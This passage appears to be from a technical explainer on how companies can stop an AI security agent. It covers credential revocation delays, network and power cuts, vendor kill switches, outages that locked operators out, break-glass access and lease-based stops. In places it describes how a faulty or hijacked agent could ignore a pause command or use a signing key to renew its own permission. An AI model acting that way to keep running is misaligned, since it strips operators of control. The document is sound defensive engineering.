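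The totals are probably less informative than they look, because the kernel applies the same rules each time. Hundreds of attempts of a few kinds may reveal little more than one attempt of each kind. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the results cover only the types of attack they tried, on one application. They tested the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the changes it allowed persisted. They assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key, and the design does not stop an insider who misuses that key. Their machine-checked proof covers the fail-closed decision, but they rely on ordinary tests for the signatures, the log and the policy. No outside team has attacked a live deployment, and Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet established how the kernel behaves under sustained heavy load. They expect an overload to cause an outage rather than a bypass, but an attacker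 who overloaded the gateway would still switch off the defence.

In the example, a gateway in front of the company's firewall and account directory would stop the defender and its sub-agents from changing either. The 03:00 task would still run, because the firewall had already accepted it. The session on the file server would also continue if the gateway had approved only the login and did not check each command. The gateway would not stop isolations, because they go over the vendor's own link to the sensors, where only the vendor can install a gateway.

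### Revoking credentials

In most cloud services, a tool carries out a call only if the call includes an access token, a string that an identity provider issues and that works for a limited time. To revoke the defender's access, an operator disables its account at the identity provider, which then issues it no more tokens. But the defender may still hold tokens issued earlier.

Whether those tokens still work after revocation depends on how the tool checks them. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two common designs. A self-contained token carries its own permissions, so the tool can verify it without contacting the issuer and goes on accepting it after it is revoked. The other kind of token only refers to a record held by the issuer. The tool has to look up that record at every call, so a revoked token fails at the next lookup.

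Suppose the tools accept self-contained tokens that last L = 60 minutes, and the defender takes r = 5 actions a minute. In the worst case, it received a new token just before the operator disabled its account. The number of actions that can follow is then

N = r × L = 5 × 60 = 300

If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 150 isolations, half the worst case. The rate has to include every token holder. If the two sub-agents have their own tokens and work at the same pace, the worst case rises to 900. A rate limit of 20 isolations an hour would hold the number to about 20, whatever the tokens allowed.

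A revocation may also take some time, d, to reach all of the identity provider's servers, and a server that has not yet received it could issue one more full-length token. The limit then becomes N = r × (L + d). With a two-minute delay, the limit is 310 actions for 60-minute tokens and 35 for 5-minute tokens. With a live check, the token's lifetime no longer matters, and N = r × d, where d is the time the revocation takes to reach the tool. The table leaves out the extra delay for tokens that tools check offline.

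| How the tool checks the token | Token works after revocation for up to | Further actions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 90-minute token | 90 minutes | 450 |
| Offline, 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 300 |
| Offline, 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 75 |
| Offline, 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 25 |
| Live, with a delay of 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 |
| Live, with a delay of 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 3 |
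| Live, with no delay | No time | 0, apart from calls in progress |

Short lifetimes are the simpler remedy, and *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, recommends them for tools that check tokens offline. The guide's alternative is to send each tool a list of revoked tokens. With a 5-minute token, however, the defender must renew its access 12 times an hour, and it loses that access mid-task if the identity provider goes down for longer than five minutes. Such a token is a simple form of lease, a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

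Microsoft addressed this with a live check called continuous access evaluation, in which its identity provider, Entra ID, notifies a service when an administrator disables an account. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, long enough for 75 more actions at five a minute. The security company ERNW measured the delays for user accounts in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). SharePoint and Teams mostly refused revoked tokens after 10 to 40 seconds, while the email service, Exchange, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, an interface software can use to manage accounts, took between a few seconds and several minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

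Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources that ERNW could check, only 33 supported live revocation. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which controls cloud servers and networks, or in Intune, which manages devices, and a defender could well use both. The harness that requests a token also determines whether to request the revocable kind, which is awkward for a kill switch because the harness may be the faulty part.

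A defender normally logs in as software rather than as a person, and coverage for software accounts is even narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, live revocation for these accounts works only for requests to Graph, and developers have to opt in. It doesn't support managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Azure manages, although Microsoft recommends them for Logic Apps workflows where possible. If a company follows this recommendation for its playbooks, their credentials are harder to steal, but revoking them takes longer.

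If live revocation fails, it can leave the defender running for longer than ordinary expiry would. Microsoft no longer relies on expiry in these sessions, so their tokens can last up to 28 hours. If a revocation never reached the tool, the defender could take 8,400 more actions. ERNW saw the longer lifetime in only seven of the 33 resources, and found that setting a sign-in frequency in the access policy brings it back to 60 to 90 minutes.

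Amazon's cloud service, AWS, instead evaluates permissions at every request, according to its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. A temporary credential lasts 12 hours by default and can last 36, but an operator can block credentials already issued by attaching a policy that denies everything. The block usually takes effect within a few minutes. At five actions a minute, a three-minute delay lets 15 more actions through, compared with 3,600 if AWS checked 12-hour credentials offline.

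The operator still has to choose the right command. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* notes that revoking temporary sessions does not affect requests signed with a user's long-term credentials. Explicitly denying access is safer than removing a permission, which may not be enough if a storage area or other resource has its own policy that lets the defender in.

All this assumes that the company knows which credentials the defender has. Sherlock recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from the identity of the person who launched it. If the defender shares an account with the backup software, disabling that account stops both, so staff may hesitate to do it. The defender might also have created a new key during the incident or found a password in a log, and disabling its main account would affect neither.

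Revocation leaves the model and the harness running, but fewer tools accept their calls. In the example, it would not cancel the 40 isolation orders, which need no company login, or the 03:00 task if the firewall runs it under its own authority. The file server might keep the session open until somebody closed it. Jobs can also fail halfway through, leaving changes that someone has to complete or reverse. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, documentation for a product that manages employees' access, warns that long operations fail if an administrator disables the software's account while they are running.

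### Cutting network access

Network engineers can block traffic between the defender and its tools at a firewall or a switch. A new rule typically takes effect within seconds, but many firewalls apply it only to new connections and let established ones continue. The engineer also has to clear those, including the session on the file server. This requires a working firewall that the engineer can access, and a rule that the defender cannot undo.

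In the example, the engineer could block all traffic between the office and the vendor's cloud. Sensors in the office would then receive no more isolation orders, including those still in the queue. But an isolated laptop can reach only the vendor, so no one could release it through the vendor's console during the block. The block would not protect laptops in employees' homes or accounts in cloud services, and the sensors would keep blocking files on their own. Once the engineer lifts the block, any orders still in the queue can go out.

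An operator can also restrict the addresses from which the defender's credentials work, but Microsoft warns that a change to the list of permitted addresses can take up to a day to take effect. ERNW found that Microsoft's services refused tokens from outside the permitted addresses with no measurable delay, though that result applies when the caller moves to a different address, not when an operator edits the list.

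TechTarget warns that a network fault can block a kill switch's command and leave the agent running. It recommends designing the agent to lock itself or limit its actions when it loses contact with the switch. This works only if the harness applies the rule. An operator who plans to both send commands and cut the network should send the commands first, because the cut may also separate the operator from the defender.

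### Removing power

If a company runs the defender on its own server, someone can switch the server off. The model and the harness on that machine stop at once, whatever state their software is in. That person needs access to the room or to a remotely controlled power unit, and a correct record of which machine to switch off. Battery backup can keep the server running if someone only turns off the building's power supply.

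Standby systems are designed to handle a loss of power, so a copy may also start elsewhere within seconds or minutes. Jobs stored on disk can resume when the power returns, and tasks already on other machines continue. The server loses the contents of its memory, which may include evidence of what went wrong. Other programs on the same hardware stop too.

If the defender runs in a vendor's cloud, the customer can switch off only its own machines. Shutting down 5,000 of them to prevent the defender from isolating them would do more damage than the isolation.

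### Kill switches on sale

Security vendors have begun to sell stops for AI agents. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced the AI Kill Switch, part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring and controlling AI agents. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can terminate a running agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines, and cut off its access to the corporate network. The product records each action in an audit trail. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reported that Falcon Guardian customers could use the kill switch immediately.

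The product was not complete at launch. CrowdStrike said it stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the machine where the agent runs. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) described the gateway as a planned control point for traffic between a company and the AI models and services it uses. So the version on sale in November seems closer to a gateway that refuses calls than to a command that ends a process. If that reading is right, an agent's process could keep running on its machine after a stop, and traffic that doesn't pass through the gateway could continue. The block on restarting addresses a weakness of simply ending a process, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention queued jobs or tasks the agent has scheduled on other systems.

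TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions similar products from several competitors. Straiker's can suspend an agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and JetStream Security's disables single agents without disturbing others. Trust3 AI's can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, which makes it a circuit breaker as well as a kill switch. These brief descriptions of vendors' products don't show how the products perform against an agent that has gone wrong.

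Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argued in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. This is a fair criticism of a product for companies with hundreds of agents. It applies less to a company that wants to stop its one defender, though that company still has to find the defender's sub-agents.

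Such a company faces a harder problem if one vendor supplies both the kill switch and the defender, because the two may depend on the same systems. CrowdStrike sells both. CrowdStrike (2025) introduced Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which coordinates AI agents in security operations. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced SafeMind, a family of security models and harnesses that will run within its Falcon platform. The kill switch uses the Falcon sensor, and one customer praised it in the announcement for running on the sensor the company already had. That makes the switch easy to install, but it could then share a sensor, a cloud service, an administrator login and an update channel with the defender.

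Such a switch could therefore fail in many of the same emergencies as the pause button in the vendor's console. A bad sensor update like the one in July 2024 could disable the switch on every machine it crashed, although the defender could not command those machines either. CrowdStrike does not say in its announcement whether the AI Kill Switch can stop the company's own agents. Buyers should ask about that, and also whether the switch works when the main console is down and whether it cancels orders already queued.

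Buying the switch from a second vendor would remove most of the shared parts, but the switch may not be able to reach the defender. The second vendor's sensor can end a process on the customer's machines but not one in the first vendor's cloud.

### Combining the points

The company in the example can revoke the credentials it granted and control its own network without anyone's help. It should probably start with the credentials, since even a restarted harness or a standby copy couldn't use them once they're revoked. Then it can delete the 03:00 task, close the session on the file server and block the vendor's cloud at the office firewall. New isolation orders and some of the 40 queued ones could still reach laptops outside the office, unless the company has a separate tool that can block the vendor's address on the laptops. Without that tool, only the vendor can stop these orders, so the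 contract should specify how quickly it will do so.

| Enforcement point | Typical delay | What must work | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Seconds to minutes, if the model complies | Console, login, harness and model | Sub-agents, queued jobs, scheduled tasks, copies, open sessions |
| Ending the harness process | Seconds | Administrator access to the host | Automatic restarts, standby copies, separate sub-agents, queued jobs, scheduled tasks |
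| Gateway that refuses tool calls | From the next call | Gateway, operator's access to it, and no route around it | The model and harness, accepted jobs, scheduled tasks, sessions in which the gateway doesn't check each command |
| Revoking credentials | Seconds to minutes with a live check; otherwise until the token expires, often 60 to 90 minutes | Identity provider or the tool's own access controls, and a full list of credentials | The model and harness, unexpired tokens, other keys, queued jobs, scheduled tasks, some open sessions |
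| Cutting network access | Seconds for new connections | Firewall or switch, and the engineer's access to it | Established connections until someone clears them, traffic by other routes, local sensor actions, queued jobs |
| Removing power | Immediate on that machine | Physical access or a remote power unit, and no battery backup | Copies elsewhere, jobs saved on disk, tasks on other machines |

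## How can operators reach the switch when the vendor, login or network is down?

Every stop in that table needs a person who can log in, reach the right machine and give it a command. In several recent outages, customers of a security vendor or cloud provider lost that ability for hours, while the protective software often kept running.

### A console that fails while the sensors work

SentinelOne sells endpoint protection that uses AI to detect and block attacks. On 29 May 2025, its commercial customers around the world could not log in to their consoles for about six hours, and their scripts lost access to SentinelOne's services too. SentinelOne (2025) traced the outage to an old control system that it was about to retire. At 13:37 UTC, a new account triggered this system, which wrongly treated differences in the network's configuration as errors and replaced the list of network routes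 with an empty one. The company announced at 19:41 that every customer had console access again, although its later timeline lists the last route repairs at 20:05.

SentinelOne designs the sensors on customers' machines to detect and respond without a constant cloud connection or a human decision, and they kept working during the outage. But security teams couldn't see what the product was blocking or respond manually, according to Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage*. The control plane (the consoles, interfaces and configuration channels through which operators manage a system) had failed. During an attack, a company would want its sensors to keep working in this situation. But if a sensor had begun to quarantine healthy files that afternoon, operators couldn't have stopped it from the console or with a script.

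All the commercial consoles depended on SentinelOne's internal network. Federal customers, who use a separate environment, kept their service. SentinelOne doesn't report any sensors malfunctioning, so customers probably didn't need the switch while they couldn't reach it.

### A fault that also breaks the login

On 18 November 2025, a single fault gave some Cloudflare customers a reason to turn off a protection and also kept them from logging in to do it.

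Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and a machine-learning model scores each request to help identify bots. The model relies on a file of "features", the request traits it uses to calculate the score. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so the model can keep up with new attacks. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file then exceeded the limit of 200 features, and the software that routes customers' traffic failed.

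| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the failure, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the bot file is the trigger, work on restoring an older version |
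| 14:24 | Engineers halt the creation and spread of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare halted the file's spread 2 hours and 53 minutes after the first detection. At first the network kept failing and recovering, because only part of the database had the new permissions and some of the files were still good. The team suspected a large attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its own infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

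Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy software to a new one. Sites on the new version returned error pages. On the old version, traffic still flowed, but every request received a bot score of zero, so the machine-learning defence turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors from sites with rules to block bots.

The owner of such a site could have ended the harm by switching off the blocking rule in Cloudflare's dashboard. But the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and the same fault had taken Turnstile down. Customers' traffic and services that the login needed both depended on the core proxy. Most users who weren't already logged in couldn't log in from 11:30 to 13:10. They had trouble again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. Cloudflare has since changed how its software behaves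 when it receives a file it can't read.

### A cloud provider underneath several vendors

A month earlier, customers of Amazon's cloud had lost their logins because of a missing entry in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a program that keeps the DNS entry for DynamoDB, a widely used database, up to date. For reliability, AWS runs three independent copies of this program at separate sites. On 20 October 2025, one copy ran slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address in AWS's Northern Virginia region. None of the three copies could repair the record, so an engineer had to do it by hand.

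Sign-in depended on that database. From 06:51 to 08:25 UTC, many customers, including some whose systems were in other regions, could not log in to AWS's management console. Servers that were already running stayed up, so a defender on one of them might have kept acting while its owner was locked out. Customers couldn't open a support case until 09:40. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check blocked legitimate users.

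The outage also reached security companies that build on AWS. SentinelOne's *[NA1] Service Interruption due to AWS Outage* (2025) reports that North American customers got their consoles back at 11:29, but that SentinelOne was investigating more console trouble at 16:07. Their endpoints remained protected. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Notification* (2025) reported problems provisioning its cloud firewall. A company that bought its defender from SentinelOne and an emergency control from another vendor could have lost access to both because one database address failed. In May 2026, SentinelOne's *[NA1] Service Interruption* (2026) attributed another disruption to a fault at AWS.

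AWS had to stop some of its own automation that day. Health checks were failing on healthy servers, and the automation was taking those servers out of service, much as a faulty security system isolates healthy laptops. Monitoring detected this at 13:52. Engineers could still reach the switch, but they didn't disable the automatic removal until 16:36, 2 hours and 44 minutes later.

Such outages are common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker run by the company Control Plane that counted 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. However, most companies use only some of the affected services.

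Two days after the tracker's count ended, a fault in gateway servers for Microsoft's email service disrupted many other products, including Defender (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Outage Hit More Than Outlook* (Jain) reports that Defender users had trouble loading portal pages. An industry executive told Business Today that the software on endpoints might keep working but wasn't connecting properly to Microsoft's servers (*Microsoft outage raises cybersecurity concerns for Indian businesses*). Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that services can move between them during a failure. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that one such move, by the Teams chat service, added load that helped trigger the fault. An earlier outage of the Defender portal, on 2 December 2025, reportedly lasted more than 10 hours (Health-ISAC, *H-ISAC TLP White Informational*, 2025).

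### Facebook's failed back door

Out-of-band access lets operators reach equipment without using the network or services it normally depends on. Facebook's out-of-band access failed along with its main network in the October 2021 outage.

Facebook (2021) recounts that, during routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links its data centres. A bug in a tool that should have blocked the command let it through, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook's DNS servers then lost contact with the data centres, treated this as a sign of a bad connection, and stopped advertising their own location to the internet. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages.

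Facebook's normal and out-of-band networks were both down, so it sent engineers to the data centres. Security measures slowed the repair because they made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's own security login. The outage lasted about seven hours. Facebook still considered the strict security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

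The shared dependency was the backbone, but Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed with it. On a mailing list for network operators, one member guessed that separate links reached only a few routers in each data centre, because linking every rack would cost too much. Nussbacher (2021) replied in *Re: Facebook post-mortems* that out-of-band access, by definition, shouldn't depend on the addresses of the network it is meant to restore.

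### Building out-of-band access

The company with 5,000 machines has a much smaller task than Facebook, because it doesn't need emergency access to everything. It needs access to the few devices that can stop the defender, and the office firewall is the obvious one to start with. Suppose the defender has blocked the office's internet gateway and the identity provider is down. An engineer at home could still reach the firewall if the company had prepared the following route:

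1. A cable runs from the firewall's management port to a console server, a small device that passes typed commands to other equipment.
2. The console server has a battery and a mobile data connection from a different carrier than the office line.
3. The engineer connects from a spare laptop that doesn't run the defender's sensor, using a numeric address because DNS may be down.
4. The engineer logs in with accounts that exist only on the console server and the firewall.
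5. The engineer blocks the vendor's cloud and clears any connections that are still open.

Each part removes a dependency that failed in one of the outages or that the defender could cut. Small conveniences can easily restore these dependencies. If an administrator later connects the console server to the ordinary company login, the route fails whenever the identity provider does. If the defender manages the console server like any other machine, it can isolate the server too. Two carriers may also lease capacity on the same cable, which the company can find out only by asking them.

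The route protects only the machines in the office, but these include servers that everyone else depends on. The last resort is to walk to the firewall. After Facebook's experience, it would be sensible to keep a metal key for the server room.

### Break-glass accounts outside the identity provider

Break-glass access means emergency credentials or procedures that an organisation keeps for when the normal ones fail. The name comes from fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass.

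Having several ways to log in helps little if they all depend on the same service. On 12 June 2025, a storage failure at an outside cloud provider took down Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare products use, for almost two and a half hours. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that all three ways of logging in to the dashboard failed. Google sign-in needed Workers KV. Password login needed Turnstile, and company single sign-on needed Cloudflare's login product, Access, both of which relied on Workers KV. Software that used Cloudflare's API with a token instead of a login page wasn't affected.

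| Way in | SentinelOne, May 2025 | Cloudflare, June 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New login to the console | No | No | No, for most users |
| Console session already open | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| API token created earlier | No | Yes | Yes |

It is therefore worth preparing an API token and a short script that uses it to pause the defender. The script can work when the login page is down, but not when the vendor's whole service is down. Keeping a console session open all night is a weaker precaution, since it would have worked in only one of these three outages.

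Emergency accounts belong on systems the company controls, such as the firewall and the account directory, and those systems should check the passwords themselves. During the AWS outage, customers in every region who used AWS's central login could not query Redshift, its data warehouse, for about an hour and a half, while customers with local accounts on their own Redshift clusters could still query them as usual. Customers who used root credentials, the most powerful login to an AWS account, got errors when logging in to the console outside Northern Virginia, so an account that bypasses the company's identity provider can still depend on somebody else's sign-in service.

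Local accounts also help if an outage stops staff from logging in to the identity provider to revoke the defender's credentials, which was the company's best first step against it. The University of Northern Iowa's *Resolved* (2026) reported sign-in errors with one such provider, Microsoft's Entra ID, on 23 February 2026. With a local account on the firewall, staff can delete the defender's permissions there instead.

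A sealed envelope in a safe is a better place for the emergency password than a password manager that opens with the company login. A physical security key can serve as the second factor without relying on email or on an app that needs the identity provider. The defender must have no control over the emergency account or the laptop staff will use to access it.

Break-glass access can also be too narrow. Cloudflare found that only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, which reached few tools. It has since built backup authorisation for 18 important services and rehearsed using it in April 2026. Wider access increases the risk of misuse and theft, but that risk seems manageable for a company that needs emergency accounts on only three or four systems.

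### Stop controls on the machine itself

Cloudflare makes a program that sends a computer's traffic through its security filters. Administrators had an emergency override to disconnect the program on every machine, but the override depended on Cloudflare's Workers KV storage service. When Workers KV failed in the June outage, the override failed along with the service it was meant to bypass.

Cloudflare's *Emergency Disconnect* describes two stops the company now offers that don't use its infrastructure. For the external stop, the customer runs a small web server that every client checks at regular intervals. The server returns a line of text that sets the emergency disconnect to true or false. Clients reach the server by its IP address, so they don't need DNS. They also compare its certificate with a previously saved fingerprint, so an impostor can't order a disconnect. Cloudflare's *Business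 Continuity Guide* says clients check every 60 seconds by default and disconnect within one or two intervals.

The local stop needs no network. Cloudflare's client watches for a file at a fixed place on the computer, which only an administrator can change, and reacts to it within 30 seconds. The client disconnects if it gets a disconnect signal from the dashboard, the server or the file, but reconnects only when all three indicate normal operation.

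These controls disconnect a network client, so users lose web filtering and access to private applications. They don't stop an AI-driven defender, but the same design would suit a defender's sensors. If those sensors checked for such a file, staff could use their ordinary device-management software to place it on all 5,000 of the company's machines, even with the vendor's cloud down. The management software would have to come from a different vendor, and the defender must not be able to block it.

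The signal can fail in two ways. First, the vendor's own program reads it, so a client that has crashed or that an attacker controls may not act on it. An administrator would then have to stop the program through the operating system, and tamper protection, which keeps intruders from switching off security software, may interfere. Second, a client that can't reach the customer's server stays in its current state. If the network fails before staff change the signal, the external stop doesn't work, and neither does the local one unless somebody can get to the machine.

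### Procedures on paper

An analyst who needs these controls at 02:30 may be unable to look up how to use them. The instructions are probably on an internal website behind the company login, and the phone list may be in the email system. Business Today reported that security providers had trouble warning clients during the Microsoft outage of November 2026 because both email and Teams were disrupted.

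Vendors can also be slow to explain an outage. SentinelOne posted its first notice on its customer portal 73 minutes after its outage began and emailed all customers only after almost five hours. It had no central status page independent of its production systems on AWS, and said it would speed up plans for one. Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester told Cybersecurity Dive that such a page, or another out-of-band channel, is crucial. A separate page can fail too, as Cloudflare's did by coincidence during its outage.

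A printed sheet for the company in the example could fit on two sides of paper:

- the numeric addresses of the firewall, the console server and the vendor's cloud;
- the exact commands that block the vendor and clear open connections, in order;
- where the emergency passwords and security keys are, and who can open the safe;
- every account and key that the defender holds, and where to delete each one;
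- mobile numbers for colleagues, and the vendor's emergency line;
- the date of the last revision.

The sheet goes out of date whenever somebody changes an address or a password, so whoever makes the change has to replace every copy. The copies shouldn't contain the passwords themselves, since a visitor could photograph them.

### Leases: stopping without a message

All these remedies help a person deliver a command. A lease covers cases where no command can get through. The defender's permission expires unless somebody renews it, so the defender stops if renewals no longer arrive.

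For the company, a lease could work like this:

1. A small server that the company runs, the issuer, signs a message that permits the defender to act for the next 60 seconds.
2. The gateway in front of the company's firewall and account directory stores the message and checks before every action that it is still valid.
3. The issuer sends a new message every few seconds as long as its switch is set to "run".
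4. To stop the defender, an analyst sets the switch to "stop", and the issuer sends nothing more.
5. When the last permission expires, the gateway refuses all further actions.

The result is the same if the network between the issuer and the gateway is down, so an analyst who can't log in to the issuer can pull out its cable. Cloudflare's external stop works the opposite way, letting the system carry on when it receives no signal.

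The gateway has to check the harness's lease, because a harness that checks its own lease might skip the check for the same reason that it doesn't respond to a pause button.

### How long the stop takes

In the worst case, the issuer renewed the lease just before the analyst turned the switch, so almost the full 60 seconds remain. If the gateway's clock is slow, it will honour the lease for slightly longer. An action that began just before the lease expired may also need time to finish. The longest delay is therefore

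T = L + e + a

where L is the length of the lease, e is the clock error and a is the time to complete an action under way. With a 60-second lease, a clock error of 2 seconds and an action that takes 15 seconds, T = 60 + 2 + 15 = 77 seconds. A defender that isolates one machine per second could start about 62 more isolations, if these passed through the gateway.

The clock error has no natural limit. If the gateway's clock is ten minutes slow, a 60-second lease lasts eleven minutes. The gateway could instead count 60 seconds from the moment the message arrives, so the clocks wouldn't need to match. The delay would then include the message's transit time, and the gateway would have to reject old messages so that nobody could resend them to keep the defender running.

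The formula can fail for queued orders, because a gateway that checks the lease only when it accepts an order can't recall that order later. The lease stops queued orders only if the sensor checks it again when carrying them out.

### How short the lease should be

A shorter lease stops the defender faster but causes more unwanted stops. Suppose the link between the issuer and the gateway fails 100 times a year, mostly for a few seconds. Forty failures last longer than 15 seconds, 12 longer than a minute, four longer than five minutes and one longer than half an hour. If the issuer renews the lease so often that it is always nearly full, the defender stops whenever a failure outlasts the lease.

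| Length of lease | Longest delay after a stop | Unwanted stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 32 seconds | 40 |
| 60 seconds | 77 seconds | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 17 seconds | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes 17 seconds | 1 |

These failure counts are invented, but a company can take real ones from its network logs. For a defender that can isolate a machine every second, a 60-second lease looks like a reasonable compromise. If a rate limit already caps it at 20 isolations an hour, a five-minute lease allows only one or two more isolations, and the company can avoid eight unwanted stops a year.

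Most unwanted stops would be brief if the defender resumed as soon as the link recovered. Resuming automatically is safe after an accidental lapse, because a deliberate stop stays in force at the issuer until a person turns the switch back. If someone had to approve every restart, a 15-second lease would require 40 approvals a year, and staff might soon approve them without checking. Attackers are a harder problem, since anyone who can cut or flood the link can switch off the defender for as long as the attack lasts.

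Many leases can also expire at once. Facebook's DNS servers followed a similar rule, withdrawing from the internet when they lost contact with the data centres. The rule makes sense when one site has a bad connection, but the loss of the backbone triggered it everywhere.

An outage of AWS's DynamoDB database in October 2025 disrupted the leases AWS uses to manage its physical servers. A management system holds a lease on each server and must check in with the server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases slowly expired during the outage. Customers' running machines continued, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned at 09:25 UTC, the system tried to renew so many leases that the renewals timed out, and the retries added to the load. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and they restored all the leases at 12:28,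 three hours after the database had recovered.

The company could cause the same problem by giving every sensor its own lease. With 5,000 sensors and a 60-second lease, the issuer must complete at least 5,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 83 renewals per second. If it can complete only 50 per second, no more than 3,000 sensors can hold a valid lease at any time. A single lease for the gateway avoids this. If the sensors do need their own leases, the company should spread out the renewals and test the issuer with all 5,000 sensors renewing at once.

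### Who should issue the lease

The vendor should not issue the leases. Suppose SentinelOne had issued leases to its customers' sensors before the outage of May 2025. If the issuing server had also lost its network routes, every lease would have expired and customers worldwide would have lost their automated response for hours. If the server had kept working, it would have kept renewing the leases, and customers would have had no console to stop it. A company with its own issuer could have left the sensors running through the outage and stopped them if they started to do harm.

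The identity provider is also a poor issuer, because its login page can fail while the service that renews the defender's access keeps working.

The company's issuer can be a very simple machine with its own local login, a battery and a physical switch. The defender should have no access to it, especially to the key that signs the leases, because a faulty or hijacked defender could use that key to renew its own permission. If the defender isolated the issuer, it would do less damage, because the lease would expire and stop the defender.

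Automatic renewal shows only that the issuer is running, so a defender that disables the wrong accounts would keep its lease until somebody noticed. The company could require the analyst on duty to confirm each hour that the defender's actions look right, but this would take 24 confirmations a day, and the defender would stop whenever the analyst forgot.

A lease at the company's gateway would not cover isolation orders, because they bypass the gateway. The vendor would have to build a check of the customer's lease into the sensor to cover those orders, and a customer could ask for that before signing the contract.

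## Why can a switch that operators do reach still fail?

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch, following the written procedure. Within a minute, many customers' websites were showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of its HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests). Seventeen days earlier, after the outage that locked customers out of the dashboard, Prince had listed "more global kill switches" among the planned improvements.

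### A combination nobody had tried

The engineers were helping customers block attacks on a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory to inspect it, and the engineers were gradually raising the size limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. That wasn't an emergency, but nobody needed the tool just then, so they turned off its test rules with the kill switch, which reaches every server within seconds.

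Each rule in Cloudflare's firewall has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules, in this case the test rules. On the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, a request now went through these steps:

1. The software reached the "execute" rule, found it switched off and correctly skipped it.
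2. The second set of rules therefore never ran and left no record of results.
3. The software then gathered the results of all the rules. For any rule marked "execute", the code assumed that a record existed.
4. The attempt to read the missing record caused an error, and the visitor got an error page.

The bug had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare had used the switch several times to end incidents, but never on an "execute" rule, so its earlier successes didn't show that it would work on one. The newer proxy, written in a programming language with stricter checks, didn't have the error.

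A company could easily have the same gap in its knowledge of its own stop. There are already 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 cases to test if a defender can take five kinds of action, a stop can arrive before, during or after each one, and either the main or the standby copy of the harness can be in charge. A company that has only ever stopped an idle defender has tried very few of them. Procedures for undoing a change can also go untested. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because the rollback procedures were flawed and engineers had never tried them in a test environment.

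Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, is "a huge fan of killswitches", but warns in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), Hochstein conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. The December outage fits this conjecture, but published incidents probably exaggerate the danger of kill switches, because companies seldom write a public report about a kill switch that worked.

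### Shared code and shared readings

Cloudflare's kill switch is part of the same system as the rules it turns off. The same program had to skip the disabled rule and then keep handling traffic, and it failed to keep handling traffic. An external switch that ends a process or blocks a connection depends much less on the faulty software.

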